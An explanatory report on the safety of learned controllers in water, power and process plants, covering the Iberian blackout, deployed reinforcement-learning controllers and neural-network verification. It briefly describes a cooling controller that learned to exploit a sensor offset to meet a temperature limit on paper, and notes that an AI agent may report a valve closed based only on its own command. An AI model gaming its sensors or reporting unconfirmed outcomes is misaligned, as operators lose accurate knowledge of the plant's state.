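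Voltage in an alternating-current grid depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Generators and large coils called shunt reactors can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Most generators also have protection that disconnects them if the voltage gets dangerously high. Disconnecting protects the generator, but it also ends any absorption the generator was providing, so the voltage on the rest of the grid rises further.

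At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost immediately by 928 MW across several provinces. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed reading of the full report, describes how each loss raised the voltage and triggered the next. By 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada trip, the grid had lost its last link to the rest of Europe.

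Some of the disconnections came too early because owners had set the voltage thresholds below the required limits or left out the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Correct settings would also have left little margin, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV and required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. Many wind and solar plants also shared substations. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, notes that overvoltage protection disconnected these substations too. The plants behind them went offline whatever their own settings were.

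Renewable plants made the swings worse by following Spanish regulations, which required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When their output fell, their absorption fell too, even if the voltage was already high. Operators had connected only about 58% of the available shunt-reactor capacity, and because they switched the reactors by hand, they had no time to connect the rest.

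Spain and Portugal had automatic defence plans, which cut off customers in stages to rebalance supply and demand. The plans activated as designed. But their designers had mainly prepared for falling frequency, the usual symptom of too little generation, and the plans could not stop a cascade driven by voltage. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

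Suppose three tanks draw on one main, and each has a trip that closes its inlet in response to a surge. When one inlet closes, the flow it was taking raises the pressure at the other two. All three trips might meet their requirements while the main bursts. Proving each trip correct separately would not reveal this hazard, because it arises from their interaction.

### Plants without a universal safe state

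Engineers can treat "off" as the safe state in many processes, but not in a nuclear reactor, because its fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Keeping the reactor safe after shutdown therefore requires water and, usually, working equipment. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down automatically at the start of the accident, and the damage came afterwards, from a lack of cooling. In one worse scenario that the President's Commission examined, with molten fuel on the containment floor, cooling would have had to continue for many months.

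On a grid, disconnection similarly protects the generator but can cut off power to a hospital. It may also be slow to reverse. After the blackout in Spain, attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several regions, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The transmission network was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day.

When too much and too little are both dangerous, operators who avoid one hazard can cause the other. Operators at Texas City kept the tower too full because a low level could damage the furnace by cutting off its flow. Operators at Three Mile Island feared too much water, so they reduced the flow that the core needed. A learned controller can acquire the same bias from its training.

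The tank's closed inlet is a safe state only for a limited time. The water lasts less than eight minutes at minimum outflow, and less than three if customers draw 0.3 m³/s. Where loss of supply is also a hazard, the requirement must specify how long the inlet may stay shut and what happens next. For example, a pair of float switches could take over and keep the level between 2 and 4 m. That fallback is also a controller, though a simple one, and needs its own sensors and a working valve.

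Changing the plant can sometimes create a safe state that control software cannot. If an overflow pipe could carry 0.5 m³/s to a drain, the designers could let the inlet fail open. Customers would keep their supply, and the excess would leave through the pipe without any signal or decision. The pipe must stay clear, and the drain must lead somewhere that can take the water. Where no such change is possible, engineers cannot just switch off a misbehaving learned controller, because something else has to keep the water, power or cooling flowing.

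### What it takes to confirm an outcome

Position feedback can correct a display that only repeats the command. A closed-position switch would expose the valve stuck at 40%, but it has to be on the part that blocks the flow, because a switch on the actuator would miss a broken shaft. Even a good switch may indicate that the valve is closed when a small gap remains, and a shut valve can leak through a worn seal. The switch also can't detect flow through a bypass pipe.

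An independent measurement of the level covers those cases. It should use a different sensor from the trip's, preferably one that works on another principle and has its own connection to the tank. Separate instruments are not always independent. At Texas City, the transmitter and the viewing window both needed repair, but leaking isolation valves prevented work on either while the unit was running. Such shared causes limit the benefit of a second sensor, as they do for a second valve.

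A backup that signals only in an emergency has a further weakness, because the absence of a signal can mean either that all is well or that the backup is broken. A second gauge that reads continuously is better, because the system can compare the two readings at all times. Another check compares the level with the flows. If 0.2 m³/s enters and 0.1 m³/s leaves, the tank's level should rise by a centimetre a second. A level reading that stayed constant would show that one of the three instruments is wrong, but not which one.

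Both kinds of evidence help only if the tank has a second way to stop the water when the valve sticks, and enough time to use it. Suppose the tank has a second shut-off valve on the same pipe, which also takes 10 s to close, and whichever valve is further closed sets the flow. The peak level then depends on what triggers the second valve.

| Trigger for the second valve | First valve sticks at 40% | First valve sticks fully open |
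|---|---|---|
| First valve not shut 12 s after the command | 4.86 m | Overflow |
| First valve still fully open 2 s after the command | Overflow | 4.82 m |
| Independent level sensor, also 2 s late, set at 4.75 m | 4.84 m | 4.99 m |
| None: the trip closes both valves at once | 4.74 m | 4.74 m |

The two position checks complement each other but still don't catch every fault in time. A valve that sticks at 90% open has left its open position, so it passes the early check, and the water reaches the rim just as the late check reports a fault. In theory, the independent level sensor handles all three cases. Its threshold has to be above 4.74 m, or it would act during every successful trip, and no higher than 4.76 m, or it would act too late when the first valve is fully open. Few level sensors could reliably measure to within 2 cm in a tank with a rippling surface.

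Closing both valves at once avoids the problem because the response doesn't wait for a diagnosis. Technicians can then use the feedback to find what needs repair. But the two valves still depend on the same level sensor and logic, and the same water flows through them, so debris could jam both. A mechanical float valve or an overflow pipe would share fewer of these causes of failure.

Falsified readings are harder to deal with than faults, because an intruder can make them agree. If both level signals pass through one network gateway, an intruder who controls it can hold both at 4.2 m. Comparing the level with the flows helps only until the intruder falsifies the flows to match. At least one measurement should therefore reach the safety logic over its own wire, outside the network that the controller uses. A gauge on the tank also lets staff check the level by eye. An AI agent's report that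 it has closed a valve needs similar checking, since it may be based only on the command the agent sent.

Operators can independently confirm a reported state only where instruments are installed, and a grid is harder to observe than a tank. Rooftop solar systems contributed to the Iberian collapse by disconnecting when the voltage rose, but Power Magazine notes that grid operators mostly could not monitor or control them. Digital Substation adds that there were too few high-resolution grid monitors to fully reconstruct the oscillations before the collapse.

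### Does compliance stand in for safety?

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island complained in 1979 that in nuclear power "the satisfaction of regulatory requirements is equated with safety." Licensing had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. A 1974 study had already shown that small leaks, like the one in that accident, were much more likely and could have the same consequences, but the regulator made no systematic use of it. A plant could therefore satisfy its reviewers about large breaks even if its operators were unprepared for a small leak.

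Researchers at George Mason University make a similar criticism of current US cybersecurity policy. Help Net Security's *The checklist problem behind critical infrastructure cyber safety* reports that they analysed 292 policy documents from 2000 to 2025. Of the obligations to withstand an attack or failure, 87% refer to external technical standards, and 61% of those references are to general IT catalogues. About half of these obligations therefore refer to catalogues that require logging and password rules but no analysis of physical hazards. The documents contain only eight obligations on recovery for systems that control physical processes, and seven of these amount to notifying the government of a failure.

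Some required security controls created hazards. Rules that lock an account after repeated failed logins kept operators out of building controls during emergencies, and encryption added delays that some safety loops could not tolerate. In the tank example, an extra 100 ms of delay at full inflow uses only 4 mm of the margin, so encryption would do no harm, but a one-minute lockout would last longer than the entire process safety time. Whether a security control is safe therefore depends on the plant, which a general catalogue cannot take into account.

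The study is limited because it counts requirements in texts rather than measuring what operators do, and because its sample leans towards defence and national security. It also covers cybersecurity policy, whereas functional safety standards such as IEC 61508 start from a specific hazardous event. The article's most striking figures come from a separate survey, in which 69% of defence contractors claimed to comply with a security standard but only 30% passed a verified assessment. They show that many claims of compliance were false, which is a different problem from genuine compliance that fails to protect anyone.

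The accidents involved both broken rules and inadequate ones. At Texas City, a supervisor initialled the startup procedure to confirm that instrument checks were complete, although most had not been done. Following the rules might well have saved lives. In Spain, some protection settings broke the rules, but the renewable plants' fixed ratio and the defence plans complied with them, so stricter enforcement would have addressed only part of the Iberian failure. The panel therefore recommended changing the rules and routinely investigating unexpected generator trips in normal operation, before they can combine into a cascade.

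Defenders of compliance can reply that nobody can certify an outcome in advance, because an inspector can examine a valve, a program and a test record, but not an overflow that hasn't happened yet. The President's Commission acknowledged a similar limit when it wrote that its meltdown calculations were only as valid as their assumptions. The difficulty is greater with learned controllers because, as ISO/IEC warns, the performance of functions built with machine learning is hard to guarantee.

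An engineer can't guarantee the physical outcome unconditionally, but verification doesn't have to stop at the controller's command, because the engineer can certify the outcome under stated conditions. For a tank with two valves, the certificate might state that the level stays below 5.0 m if inflow never exceeds 0.5 m³/s, outflow never drops below 0.1 m³/s, the level signal is accurate and at most 2 s late, and at least one valve closes within 10 s. An inspector can test this by jamming each valve in turn at several positions, at minimum outflow, and measuring the peak level with a separate gauge. The operator can then monitor the conditions for as long as the plant runs. If the utility later installs a larger inlet pump, the inflow limit of 0.5 m³/s no longer holds, and the certificate is invalid until someone repeats the calculation.

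## Which learned controllers already run infrastructure?

Learned controllers have run cooling systems and chemical process units for years, some without a person approving each action. The best-documented cases are Google's data centres, two commercial cooling plants, a distillation column in Japan and a fusion experiment in Switzerland. Operators and researchers have published good evidence on energy use and accuracy, but much less on dangerous failures.

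### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built software that recommended cooling settings to data-centre staff. The staff said carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and asked for automation. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the software's successor, which controls the cooling directly in several data centres.

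Every five minutes, cloud software reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks forecast how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperatures. The software discards combinations whose forecasts are too uncertain or that break the operators' limits, then sends the most efficient remaining combination to the data centre. The local control system checks the commands against its own limits before carrying them out. If a safety limit is breached, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, and staff can return to the older rule-based control at any time.

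Cooling efficiency was at first 12% better than before AI control, and the improvement grew to about 30% over nine months. This comparison also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Gamble and Gao write that the system operates safely, but they don't count breached limits, automatic transfers or human overrides. They also held the controller to a narrower operating range for safety and planned to widen it later, so a clean record in the narrow range would be weak evidence of safety in the wider one.

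Researchers still disagree about what kind of controller this was. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it could be a form of predictive control. The distinction is unclear even within Google. *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control* (Lu, Ryu and colleagues, 2018) presents a controller for a server floor's temperature and airflow as reinforcement learning, despite the title. The label matters little for safety, because in either case a temperature limit holds only if the forecast is right.

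### Two commercial cooling plants

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest technical account. DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane adapted the data-centre method to the chilled-water plants of a university campus and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes the controller chose 12 values. Some were setpoints for conventional control loops, such as a chiller water temperature between 40 and 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C), and others were the numbers of pumps and cooling towers to run.

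The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. It first generated up to 100,000 actions that satisfied all the action limits. Ten neural networks, trained from different starting weights, then forecast the energy use and the 24 constrained readings for each action, usually over the next 15 minutes. If μ is the average forecast of a reading, σ the spread among the ten networks and u the upper limit, an action survived only if

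μ + ασ ≤ u, with α = 1.

With a limit of 45 °F, the controller would reject an action with an average forecast of 44.6 °F and a spread of 0.5 °F, because the sum is 45.1 °F. Of the remaining actions, it usually picked the one with the lowest forecast energy use, again adding the spread as a penalty. In 5% of cases, it tried a promising action with a less certain result to learn from it.

The software could guarantee the 59 action limits because it checked the commands directly. Checking the 24 limits on readings depended on the forecasts, and Luo and colleagues found those limits impossible to guarantee.

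The old rule-based control remained the default, and a building operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the network's commands. The plant reverted to rule-based control if the network broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the network off by hand.

For three months at each site, the network and the rules controlled the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and cooling load, and found energy savings of 9% at the campus and 13% at the complex. This is stronger evidence than Google's before-and-after comparison, particularly because Trane had tuned the rules beforehand. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment has the least spare capacity to absorb a mistake.

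Luo and colleagues also found that the network kept the readings within limits most of the time, about as often as the rules did. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, and the team relaxed them during the trial. An average rate doesn't show how large the worst breach was or how long it lasted. The researchers mention that the plant sometimes rejected the network and returned to the rules, but they don't say how many times. Some of these occasions helped them find faulty sensor data.

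The team's early networks showed how a learned controller can look accurate and still be unsafe. The old rules had kept many settings constant, so the historical data showed little about their effects. The networks learned to ignore the proposed action and forecast from the plant's condition alone. Their average error was still low, but they couldn't distinguish a safe action from an unsafe one. The team found the problem by changing one action at a time and comparing how the forecast changed with what engineers expected. They fixed it by selecting the networks' inputs by hand and training only on data from days when the network controlled the plant.

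The second finding concerns a temperature limit of 45 °F in the common supply pipe. One chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor in the pipe, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47 °F, which made the pipe's sensor read 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe's sensor is correct. But if that sensor reads 2 °F too low, the controller has learned to exceed the limit without the sensor showing it.

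### A distillation column in Japan

Yokogawa (2023), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that the synthetic-rubber company ENEOS Materials had formally adopted its reinforcement-learning controller. The controller runs a distillation column, a tower that separates liquids by boiling point, at a plant in Yokkaichi. Conventional control had not kept the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes until the controller took over both. A wrong level in such a tower can be dangerous, as the Texas City refinery explosion showed.

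Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a trade article sponsored by Yokogawa, summarises a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Engineers built a simulator from plant data, trained the controller on it, and retrained the controller whenever its behaviour was hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the settings they accepted. After that, the controller set the valves directly, within rule-based limits and with the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks and shutdowns) still active. Operators could stop it at any time.

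According to PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025), the software runs on a separate station above the plant's distributed control system and exchanges data with it over a standard industrial link. The control system can therefore keep working if the AI station stops.

The first test ran for 35 days in January and February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and by the time of the announcement it had lasted almost a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over that period, and the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant. Steam use fell by 40% relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

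This account does include a count of overrides, which was zero in 840 hours. HSE's limit for ordinary control is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, a period more than a hundred times longer than the test. Even four years is only about 35,000 hours, or a third of that period. The term "model-related" also leaves room for judgement, because someone has to decide whether a bad command came from the model or from a faulty sensor that misled it. Neither account gives the number of times the limits blocked a command or an interlock acted.

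### A tokamak in Switzerland

A tokamak is a ring-shaped vessel used in fusion research that confines hot plasma with magnets. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) gave one neural network control of all 19 magnetic coils in the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the coil voltages 10,000 times a second, a job that normally takes several conventional controllers.

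The network learned entirely in simulation. Whenever the simulated plasma reached a forbidden state, or a coil carried too much current, the run ended with a large penalty. The researchers varied the plasma's properties at random and added noise and delays so the network would not depend on one version of the simulator. They also allowed for a known defect in the real power supplies, which could stick at zero when a coil's current changed direction. After they penalised currents near zero, the network learned to apply more voltage when the current changed direction.

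In each experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the network at a preset moment. The network then ran for about a second or less, with the same weights as in simulation. In the first demonstration, the researchers aimed to keep the plasma current within 5 kA of its target and the plasma's edge within 2 cm. The root-mean-square errors were 0.62 kA and 0.75 cm.

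These results measure accuracy, not how often disruptions occur. Disruptions are sudden losses of the plasma that can damage a large machine. Degrave and colleagues write that training discourages disruptions but doesn't guarantee that the controller will avoid them. For tokamaks that can't tolerate disruptions, they recommend a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

Later work on the same machine gave the learned component less authority. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), researchers used reinforcement learning before the experiment to plan how to shut the plasma down. They considered this easier to apply to safety-critical tokamaks than real-time control by a neural network. After a few trial runs, five consecutive plasmas ended safely at low current and energy, though the researchers advise caution because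 the sample is small.

Other groups are continuing to work on real-time control. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a partnership on SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building to produce more fusion power than it consumes. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind partners with fusion startup* (2025), the partners planned to start by simulating the plasma and also to test whether AI could help run the machine.

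### More recent deployments and trials

Process plants have gone furthest since then. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated controllers from Yokogawa directly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa calls them AI agents, but they were trained by reinforcement learning and aren't built on a language model. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes training on a simulator, followed by a three-phase introduction at the plant. Yokogawa connected the controllers to the plant's production control system so that existing safety functions would still apply. Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco's Fahili gas plant* reports early results that include using 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. A failure here could be more dangerous than in an office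 building because acid gas commonly contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous.

The refining company ENEOS Corporation has a separate programme with Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. Their system has run a butadiene unit at the Kawasaki refinery since January 2023, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023). In January 2024 it also took over a crude oil distillation unit, where it adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that the distillation unit has 930 sensors and that the system outperforms manual operation in economy, stability and efficiency, which are all measures of ordinary running.

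Most research on learned controllers for buildings has stayed in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites an earlier review in which only 11% of reinforcement-learning studies had reached a real building. Security and robustness were among the obstacles. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) likewise finds that evidence from deployments has not kept up with the algorithms.

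Some household trials give the learned controller more direct control than the commercial cooling plants did. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026), a network in an occupied house near Madrid sets the heat pump's water temperature and the position of every underfloor valve. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a third less engineering effort than model predictive control in a new house, but they had difficulty starting the learned controller safely. A similar start-up period might be unacceptable at a chemical plant, even if a cold living room is tolerable.

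District heating serves many customers from shared pipes, so a control failure can affect a whole neighbourhood. *On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Control for Optimal Energy Sharing and Temperature Regulation* (2025) proposes a temperature regulator for such networks that needs no model of the system. Its developers prove that it converges to an optimal controller and demonstrate it in case studies. Convergence concerns only the end result of learning, so customers would also need protection from the regulator's actions before it converges.

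### Evidence on dangerous failures

A controller can cut steam use by 40% and still overfill a vessel once in five years. Its savings and product quality over thousands of ordinary hours don't show how it would handle a few minutes with a blocked sensor and an unusual load, when an accident could happen. None of the trials was long enough to measure how often such accidents happen.

A large number of decisions does not make up for a short trial. The network controlling the TCV tokamak made about 10,000 decisions in a second, so close together that most were made under nearly the same conditions as the one before. The network at each commercial cooling plant, which was in control on alternate days, made roughly 13,000 over three months of changing weather and demand.

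Safeguards can also hide a controller's mistakes. Suppose a network proposes too high a level for the water tank every night, and the PLC's setpoint limit blocks it each time. The tank never overflows, so neither the trip nor the operators have to intervene. After a year, the utility might take this clean record as a reason to raise the limit, even though the network was wrong every night.

Operators could learn much more by logging every blocked command, the size and duration of every breach, and every transfer to the backup or demand on the safety system. Alternating days between the network and the old controller, as in the commercial trials, would allow a direct comparison. If the tank's trip acted six times on the network's days and once on the old controller's, operators would have good reason to investigate the network, even if it saved electricity and no water was spilled.

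### Authority and backup

| Case | What the network controlled | How often it acted | Limits and fallback | Trial and result | Breaches and overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment, within a narrowed range | Every 5 minutes | Local check of each command; rule-based control; human override | 9 months; efficiency gain rose from 12% to about 30% | No count |
| Two commercial cooling plants | 12 setpoints and equipment choices | Every 5 minutes | 83 limits; rule-based control; operator's switch | 3 months each, on alternate days; 9% and 13% less energy | Limits kept about as often as under the rules; transfers not counted |
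| ENEOS Materials column | Two valves | Not stated; operators had acted about every 15 minutes | Rule-based limits; existing interlocks; return to conventional operation | 35 days, then years of use; 40% less steam for level control | No takeovers in the first 840 hours; no count of blocked commands |
| TCV tokamak | 19 coil voltages | 10,000 times a second | Conventional start; fallback or interlock advised for less tolerant machines | About a second or less per run; errors well within target | No disruption rate |

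The network with the most complete control operated a research machine for about a second at a time. The networks that ran for months or years had narrower tasks, on processes slow enough for a person or a conventional system to step in. The water tank allows less time for that, since it can overflow in under a minute. A controller that acts every five minutes could choose the tank's target level, but a faster system would have to close the valve.

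None of the four networks served as the plant's safety function, and none supplied water or electricity to the public. For the cooling systems and the column, most of the safety case depended on equipment that engineers could assess without understanding the network. That argument is sound only if the equipment doesn't share the network's weaknesses. For example, a limit checked against the miscalibrated sensor in the chilled-water pipe would have allowed the wrong temperature that the network selected.

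The fallbacks also varied in quality. In the commercial trials, the old rules ran the plant every second day, which showed that they still worked. On the Japanese column, conventional loops had never been good enough alone, so the fallback is operators adjusting two valves by hand. ENEOS Materials says it adopted the controller partly because experienced staff were retiring. After four years of automatic operation, fewer people may have the practice to take over, and the company would need regular manual shifts or simulator training to keep the fallback usable.

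## What can be proved about a neural network on its own?

The simplest proofs about a learned controller leave out the plant and treat the trained network as a fixed function f from readings to commands. Fink and colleagues give the general form of the problem. An engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, then asks whether

x ∈ X implies f(x) ∈ Y.

This is open-loop verification. A proof covers every input in X, including those that nobody would have thought of testing.

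### Writing plant requirements as sets

Suppose a learned controller for the tank takes two readings, the level h and the outflow q, and outputs the valve opening u, from 0 (shut) to 1 (fully open). The requirement that the tank must not overflow does not fit the form, because it concerns the water level over time. An engineer first has to derive a rule about single commands from it. With the inlet fully open and the outflow at its minimum, the water rises another 24 cm beyond the reading at which the controller orders the valve to close. If the order comes at 4.25 m, the water peaks at 4.49 m, just below the trip. Any opening under 20% stops the rise, so a limit of 10% leaves some margin:

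X = {4.25 ≤ h ≤ 5.0 and 0.1 ≤ q ≤ 0.5}, Y = {u ≤ 0.1}.

A second requirement might be that ripples on the surface don't make the valve swing back and forth. For example, an error of 1 cm in the level should change the opening by at most 5 percentage points. At a level of 3.0 m and an outflow of 0.2 m³/s, that becomes

X = {2.99 ≤ h ≤ 3.01 and q = 0.2}, Y = {u within 0.05 of f(3.0, 0.2)}.

This covers only one operating point. Fink and colleagues write that most tools handle only such local problems because the general problem is hard to solve. A general version of the ripple rule would compare two runs of the network on any two levels 1 cm apart. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating these problems, could not describe several runs of one network until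 version 2.0 came out that year.

### How a verifier bounds a network

A network with two neurons is enough to show how the methods work:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x from 0 to 1.

ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Let x be how far the water is below its target level, in metres, and let y be the valve opening. As x increases, y rises to 0.5 and then stays there. To keep the inflow at or below 0.3 m³/s, y must never exceed 0.6. It is easy to see from the formula that the network meets this requirement, but a verifier needs a method that also works for thousands of neurons.

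Bound propagation passes the whole input set through the network, layer by layer. The simplest version computes an interval of possible values for each neuron. Take the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), with x between 0 and 1. The first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron receives a value between −0.5 and 0.5, so its output lies between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the two intervals puts y between −0.5 and 1, while the true range is 0 to 0.5. The computed interval is correct but too wide to prove a requirement such as y ≤ 0.5. The upper bound of 1 is too high because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 1 with the second neuron's output at x = 0.5 or less, and no single x produces both.

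Linear bounds avoid this by keeping track of the shared input. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes them. If a neuron's input z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, two straight lines enclose its output:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

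The verifier works backwards from the output, replacing each ReLU with whichever line keeps the bound valid, until only the inputs remain. In the example, this gives y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5), where α is the slope of one of these lines. With α = 0, the bound reaches 1, which is no better than plain intervals. With α = 1, it is 0.5 for every x, so a single pass proves the requirement. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes automatically.

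One pass is often not enough for a larger network. Branch and bound cuts X into pieces and bounds each piece separately. If the verifier cuts the example at x = 0.5, the second neuron is off in the left half, where y = x, and on in the right half, where y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. These expressions are exact, so they give the true range and prove that y is at most 0.6.

The same cut would not be enough with plain intervals, because on the right half they still allow an output of 1 from the first neuron and 0 from the second. The verifier would have to cut that half into five pieces, each 0.1 wide, to bring the upper bound down to 0.6. Better bounds therefore reduce the number of pieces needed. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. It cuts each undecided piece along its longest side, or along the input that affects the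 bound most.

Splitting the input ranges into pieces works well for a controller with few inputs. Halving each range gives four pieces with two inputs, but about a million with 20. For networks with many inputs, a verifier can branch on the neurons instead, taking each ReLU that could be either off or on and checking the two cases separately.

Exact encoding hands all these cases to a general-purpose solver. For the second neuron, an engineer introduces its output r and a switch d that must be 0 or 1:

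r ≥ 0, r ≥ x − 0.5, r ≤ 0.5d, r ≤ (x − 0.5) + 0.5(1 − d).

If d = 0, r must be 0 and x must be at most 0.5. If d = 1, r must equal x − 0.5 and x must be at least 0.5. An optimisation solver can then find that the maximum of x − r is 0.5. Equivalently, a logic solver can check whether any x makes y greater than 0.6, and it finds that none does. The problem gets harder as the number of switches grows. A network with 128 hidden neurons could need 128 switches, which have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible settings. Solvers rule out most settings without trying them, but Li and colleagues still find that exact methods typically scale poorly.

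Searching for counterexamples takes much less computation than proving that none exist. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from many inputs, repeatedly adjusts each one to bring the output closer to a violation, and moves it back into X if it leaves. If the requirement were y ≤ 0.4, a search starting at x = 0.1 would increase x and soon find a violation, for instance at x = 0.45. α,β-CROWN typically begins with such a search, because a requirement that has a counterexample cannot be proved. If the search finds none, it tries a single pass of linear bounds, and uses branch and bound only if that fails.

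A verifier is sound if the requirement holds whenever the verifier reports a proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always produces either a proof or a counterexample.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals or linear bounds, single pass | Yes | No | Bounds become too loose in deep networks |
| Branch and bound | Yes, if the bounds are | In principle, for ReLU networks | The number of pieces can grow exponentially |
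| Exact encoding | Yes | Yes, for ReLU networks | The number of undecided neurons |
| Counterexample search | Gives no proofs | No | Finding nothing does not show that nothing exists |

Soundness matters more for safety. An incomplete verifier may leave an engineer without an answer, but an unsound one can approve a dangerous controller.

### The CERN cooling towers

In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues tried these methods on a controller for the cooling towers of the Large Hadron Collider. Hot water enters each tower at the top and air enters at the bottom. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off, and in bypass mode the water is not sprayed through the tower. The controller must choose the mode and fan speed that keep the outgoing water within strict temperature limits while using the least energy.

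The engineers trained a network to imitate a model predictive controller that was too demanding to run easily on a PLC. The network takes three temperatures as inputs, has four hidden layers of eight neurons each, and outputs the mode and fan speed. They did not intend to put this preliminary version into production.

The researchers checked six properties with three tools: PLCverif, CERN's model checker, which worked directly on the PLC program; Z3, a logic solver; and nnenum, a verifier built for neural networks. Times are in seconds, and the times for the first two properties are averages over several checks.

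| Property | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network can select each mode | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Inputs found |
| The fan speed can fall in each of four ranges | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Inputs found |
| In ventilation mode, the fan runs at 60% to 100% | 2,469 | 1,049 | no result | Violated |
| Rising temperatures do not end ventilation mode | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Violated |
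| The mode scores never overflow | 11 | no result | no result | Proved |
| A slight change in the inputs does not change the mode | 3,517 | 2,820 | no result | Violated |

For the first two properties, a counterexample is good news because it shows that what the engineers asked about can happen. Fink and colleagues show how to phrase the fan-speed question for a verifier. X contains all permitted temperatures, and the claim is that the speed always stays outside a range such as 60% to 80%. A counterexample is a set of temperatures that produces a speed inside the range. A proof would mean that the fan can never run at those speeds, which might point to a design error.

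The only proof concerned arithmetic. The network uses exponentials to convert its scores for the three modes into positive shares, and these exponentials can grow too large for the PLC's number format. A negative share would indicate such an overflow, and PLCverif proved that no share is negative.

The fan-speed violation was a real defect. When the researchers entered the counterexample's temperatures into Siemens' PLC simulator, the fan speed was wrong there too. The violation in the last row is less worrying, since any controller that switches between modes has borders where a tiny change in temperature changes the mode. The counterexamples lie on those borders, which can help an engineer judge whether the borders are in sensible places.

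The formulas printed in the paper show how easily a requirement can change when it is formalized. The check on rising temperatures covers only readings above one set of starting temperatures (23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees), so a proof would not have established the rule for others. The formula for the fan range lacks the "NOT" that begins all the others, so read literally it requires the fan to run outside its range. The two formulas also use different numbers for ventilation mode, 0 and 2. These may be misprints, and the simulator did confirm the fan defect.

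PLCverif was generally the slowest tool, but only it could express all six properties. To use nnenum, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to copy the weights into another format by hand, split the network in two because nnenum accepts only one output, and remove the final exponential step. They also tried two other verifiers, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. They recommend using PLCverif as long as it is fast enough, then switching to a neural-network verifier whose results engineers check in a simulator.

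The researchers also tested every possible input. They had rounded the temperatures to a tenth of a degree within limited ranges, which left 273,921 combinations, and the tests took 288 seconds in total. This amounts to a proof if the network can receive only those values, and it was faster than PLCverif on four of the six properties. But it soon becomes impractical, because one more decimal place would mean about 261 million combinations and roughly three days of testing.

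The tank controller is also small enough to test on every input. Measuring the level in millimetres and the outflow in litres per second gives about two million combinations, which would take 35 minutes to test at CERN's rate. For a controller with two or three coarse readings, testing every input on the actual device may provide the most convincing evidence available, because it requires no translation or verifier.

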